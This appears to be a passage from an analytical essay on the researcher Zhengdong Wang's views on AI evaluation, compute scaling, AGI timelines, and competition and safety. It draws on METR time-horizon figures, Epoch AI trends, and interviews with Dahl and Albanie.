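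The predictions about novels and courts are much harder to check. If a book needs years of readers to become a classic, nobody can know yet whether a model wrote one in 2025 or 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers two legal tests, LegalBench and CaseLaw, but a test needs an answer key, and people disagree about the right answers in contested cases. Wang may still be asking too much of AI here. Litigants accept human judges' rulings without sharing the judges' idea of justice, partly because they can appeal, and they might accept an AI judge's rulings in the same way.

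Wang expected cheap computing to make evaluations faster, but the optimistic conclusion has become harder to apply because building a good evaluation still takes people, who are becoming the bottleneck. ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* describes laboratories going from undergraduates to PhDs to experts in a field for test questions, after which models began catching the experts' mistakes. Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, assuming it could find someone willing. Lee also expects a growing gap between the abilities people can measure and the ones they care about.

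### Could anything refute the pessimistic conclusion?

If a model did write a great novel, Wang could say that critics had worked out how to state what makes a novel great, and that the model had merely passed their test. Anyone can describe a success as an evaluation after the fact. If that is allowed, no achievement could count against the claim that AI falls short on what people struggle to state.

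Wang's best defence is that the *2024 letter* named cases in advance: classic writing, impartial legal judgement and the kind of insight that led to scaling laws. It would be fair to call Wang wrong if a model regularly came up with ideas as good as scaling laws before researchers could say what they were rewarding, even if somebody devised a test afterwards.

Something like that has arguably happened already. Early language models learned to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, though they were trained only to predict the next word. Wang mentions this ability as one of several that used to arrive together as models grew. Its appearance suggests that AI can acquire a skill before anyone thinks to ask for it. Wang could still say that researchers can't reliably improve such a skill until they can measure it. That is a more modest claim than saying that AI will fall short,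 but it is easier to defend.

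## What changed Wang's mind about how far AI will go?

In 2026 Wang told Dahl on Dialectic, "I used to think [AGI] wasn't going to happen in my lifetime", and said he now thinks it will. This is the only change in his timeline that has mattered to him. He thinks the news makes a person ask sooner what they value, whether it feels like a terminal diagnosis or a lottery win. CastFox, a podcast directory, dates the podcast's 46th episode to 11 May 2026 and its 47th to 27 May. At that pace, Wang's interview, the 53rd, would have come out around the end of August.

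Wang had already described the change in his annual letter of 30 December 2025. In Dahl's summary, Wang argues there that it would be stranger for AI progress to slow down than to continue. Wang had felt late to AI for years, and had worked in the field for five of those years before, as Dahl puts it, the wave crashed over him.

### The thousandfold experiment

A result from Wang's own work seems to have played a large part in changing his mind. According to a machine-made summary of *2025 Letter*, he gave an agent in a simulated world a thousand times more compute, and it then moved so smoothly that he suspected a bug. He didn't think he could have operated it that well himself.

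The summary is a weak source. It misdates "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, to the 1970s, so its other details may also be wrong. It also omits the experiment's date and the agent's task. Wang co-wrote *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, so the agent may have been a version of SIMA, but that is a guess.

If the account is roughly right, the result understandably made an impression. Someone whose agent keeps walking into walls will usually look for a cleverer design, perhaps with separate parts for recognizing objects, planning a route and moving. If a thousand times more compute fixes the problem, much of that extra design work is unnecessary.

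A thousandfold increase is also less exotic than it sounds. The *2025 Letter* summary puts the growth in training compute at four to five times a year. At that rate, the time needed for a thousandfold increase is between

log 1000 / log 5 ≈ 4.3 years and log 1000 / log 4 ≈ 5.0 years.

A researcher who sees what a thousandfold increase in compute does to one system therefore has some idea of what five years of growth might do to others. But this was one agent in one simulated setting, and moving smoothly is far from doing the full range of intellectual work. People are also more likely to remember the time more compute worked than the times it made little difference.

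### Testing AI on a problem you know

Wang told Dahl on Dialectic that people should choose a problem they know extremely well, predict how AI will do on it, and then watch what happens, since he doesn't expect someone else's experiment to convince them. He had set himself tests like this for five years, and his predictions kept turning out wrong.

The problem has to be familiar because a model can seem more capable than it is. It may have seen the answer during training, or found a shortcut that works only on the easy cases. Someone who doesn't know the problem well can't detect this from a fluent answer. Wang wanted problems where a model "can't cheat ... in ways that I would know about".

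Albanie describes much the same experience in *Reflections on 2025*. He thinks engineers come to believe in compute only when scale shocks them in a field they know too well to be easily impressed. He had spent months at Oxford designing computer vision systems with helpful assumptions about images built in, and in early 2021 a simpler system beat his approach because it was trained with far more compute. He spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock. He had already read the research on scaling, but it had not had the same effect. He says that many senior engineers had their own shock in 2025, and that colleagues who had been publicly sceptical began quietly using the models every day.

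This is a good way to find out whether your scepticism is too strong. It is weaker evidence for anyone else, who has to take the expert's word for how hard the problem was. It also works properly only if people count the predictions that were too high as well as those that were too low. Wang has made at least one that was too high, the half-joking suggestion in the 2024 letter that AI would pass every test in 2025. An expert whose forecasts keep coming out too low should raise them, but a run of surprises on particular problems isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive.

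### The "compute theory of everything"

Dahl and MBI Deep Dives disagree about whether this phrase is Wang's or Albanie's. Albanie used it as the title of the first part of his essay, which he wrote at the end of 2025. In a footnote, he thanks "ZD", which is also Dahl's nickname for Wang, for comments on a draft and technical criticism of how he framed the argument. He also recommends ZD's writing on the topic and mentions spending many hours discussing it with colleagues that year. Albanie never claims to have invented the phrase, and writes as if engineers already used it. It probably came out of those conversations, but the two pieces don't show who said it first.

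The theory is much older. As Albanie tells it, Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that AI was disappointing because its computers were far too weak. Moravec estimated that the human optic nerve does about ten billion edge-detecting operations a second, over a million times more than the computers at Stanford could manage. He compared his colleagues to people who had tried to build aircraft with flapping wings when they needed a bigger engine.

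Moravec wrote in 1998 that from about 1960 to 1990, a typical AI researcher had a machine that ran about a million instructions a second, because funding went to more researchers with small machines. When researchers got machines hundreds of times faster in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognize speech. Moravec estimated that human-level thinking would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, and expected affordable computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. Sutton's lesson for researchers, in a 2019 essay, was that general methods that can use more compute, mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

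This is an impressive record, but it doesn't show that compute is enough. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that better training techniques and data cut the cost of developing models by a factor of three each year, without extra compute. Sutton could say that the techniques that last are those that make good use of compute, which seems right, but somebody still has to find them. Compute may therefore do more to determine which ideas succeed than to produce them.

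Albanie's praise for Wang isn't independent, because they are colleagues and Wang had helped improve Albanie's draft. Dahl hadn't met Wang before reading the letter, and Mullenweg mentions no connection to Wang in *two links*, but neither examines the letter's argument closely.

### The trends behind the letter

According to the *2025 Letter* summary, the argument rests on trends in the length of the tasks AI can do, in training compute and in chips.

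A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The summary gives its doubling time as seven months. METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) gives 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, four times that of o1 about a year earlier. Albanie gives about five minutes for the best model in early 2024 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. That is nearly six doublings in under two years, or one about every four months, though he warns that the uncertainty around the latest figure is very wide.

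From 4 hours 49 minutes, a doubling every seven months would give about 16 hours by the end of 2026. That looks about right or even cautious, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But how long a task agents can handle depends heavily on the kind of task. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, though these are shorter than the tasks on which Opus 4.5 had already reached 50 percent in METR's tests. Albanie also asks how to measure work that takes a whole team, which nobody has worked out.

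Another sign of progress, besides time horizons, is a score that combines many tests, which Albanie worked on with Epoch AI. The method assumes that a single underlying ability explains much of how well a model does on all of them, like the "g factor" that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed for people, and estimates that ability from the results. He says the scores have recently started rising much faster. In May, Jack Clark used the index, which covers more than 40 tests, to argue that AI would probably improve a lot faster than people expect (*Import AI 458*, 2026). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in the matter, but the scores come from Epoch AI.

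The trend in compute is harder to keep going. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, as Moore's law is usually stated, chips improve about 1.4-fold a year. To increase training compute four- or fivefold, a company has to use about three times as many chips each year, or run them for longer. Tripling the number of chips every year for five years means using 243 times as many. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't sustain the rate at which they were scaling up reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind their reasoning models. Better techniques partly make up for this. If they add a threefold gain each year and compute grows four- or fivefold, the combined gain is 12- to 15-fold a year, and a thousandfold improvement takes less than three years.

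Compute may also get more expensive for a while. Clark describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that it could cost ten times as much or more in the coming years, because AI systems will be able to do such valuable things with it. Patel expects prices to fall again once robots do much of the work of making chips. A price rise for this reason would hardly support the sceptics, because it would mean that AI had become extremely useful.

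In a passage reproduced online under the heading *2025 letter by Zhengdong Wang*, Wang draws on Herbert Simon's idea that firms are information-processing systems, with a hierarchy and limited powers of thought. Firms also learn as they produce more, and the cost of making each unit falls predictably. People were therefore organizing themselves to process information long before they had computers, and Wang suggests one might extend the trend behind Moore's law back 400 years, to the invention of the joint-stock company.

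The passage gives no unit for comparing a seventeenth-century trading company with a chip, though the idea is attractive. The idea also fits the 2023 essay rather well, because a very long trend in information processing is compatible with the steady growth that Wang and Ramani expected to continue.

### How far Wang now thinks AI will go

According to the *2025 Letter* summary, Wang expects AGI in 8 to 15 years. He gave Dahl no such range, and the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "in my lifetime".

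In the interview with Dahl, Wang said AI models were becoming a "super laser" that will solve whatever people point it at. He suspects that much of what looks like genius is a very large search. His example is move 37, which astonished professionals when DeepMind's AlphaGo program played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Wang thinks the move would seem fairly obvious to someone who had looked at all the millions of alternatives. He expects the same to happen in office work and eventually in invention. Go is a favourable case, though, because it has a clear objective, which most inventions lack.

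Wang seems to accept this. He told Dahl on Dialectic that even self-improving AI is "just some kind of meta-search", and that it only postpones the question of what makes a good evaluation. That was the hard question in the 2024 letter too, so he has changed his mind more about timing than about what is difficult. He also thinks AI could overtake people quickly and still know hardly anything about reality.

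He still believes in the "human premium" from the 2023 essay. Readers may enjoy a machine's writing more, but writer and reader can agree that only the human version counts, because a person spent part of a short life writing it.

The *2025 Letter* summary also separates first-order effects (what models will be able to do) from second-order effects (how schools, jobs, elections and copyright law will respond). It describes the first as fairly predictable from the trends and the second as much less so. Its example is a remark by the investor Peter Thiel about Elon Musk, who expects a billion humanoid robots within ten years but still worries about budget deficits. Thiel concludes that Musk hasn't thought it through, because growth on that scale would eliminate the deficits. The two kinds of effect are probably harder to separate than this suggests. If voters block data centres or investors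 lose patience, compute will grow more slowly, and so models will improve more slowly.

In the same summary, Wang wants economists, philosophers, artists and others to take a bigger part in these discussions. He told Dahl in the interview that people who dislike big technology companies deciding everything should get involved. He is impatient with people who call AI a scam while begging it to stop disrupting their field. He also thinks researchers who consider public storytelling beneath them shouldn't be surprised if society adopts gloomier stories than their own.

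### Competition and safety

Wang's faith in competition as a guard against concentrated power reflects a more general belief in pluralism, which he told Dahl on Dialectic may be "the most highly prized value to me".

The usual objection is that competition makes companies careless. Suppose three companies each want to spend another two months testing a new model. Any one that does so alone loses customers and researchers to the other two, so all three release early, even though each would have preferred that they all wait. Many people inside the companies seem to feel this pressure. Clark reports that in the summer of 2026 about 1,337 employees asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. They would need a government's help less if each company could easily slow down by itself. Robert Wright and Holly Elmore, who works for the campaign group PauseAI US, discussed the appeal on 30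 July for the NonZero Newsletter (2026), including whether it had asked for too little.

Competition may also increase misuse, which worries Wang more than AI escaping control. A malicious user needs only one company with weak safeguards, and the more companies have powerful models, the more likely one of them is to be careless.

Wang could answer that a government able to set the pace of AI would hold a great deal of power, and that strict rules tend to protect companies that are already large. Both dangers are real, but pluralism requires many companies without requiring them to move as fast as they can. A testing period that applied equally to all of them would remove much of the reason to rush and still leave them competing.

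The compute theory itself raises a harder problem for Wang. If compute largely decides who has the best AI, power will tend to go to whoever can buy the most compute. If the price of compute rises tenfold, as Patel thinks it might, fewer companies will be able to afford to train the strongest models, and there may be much less competition to rely on.
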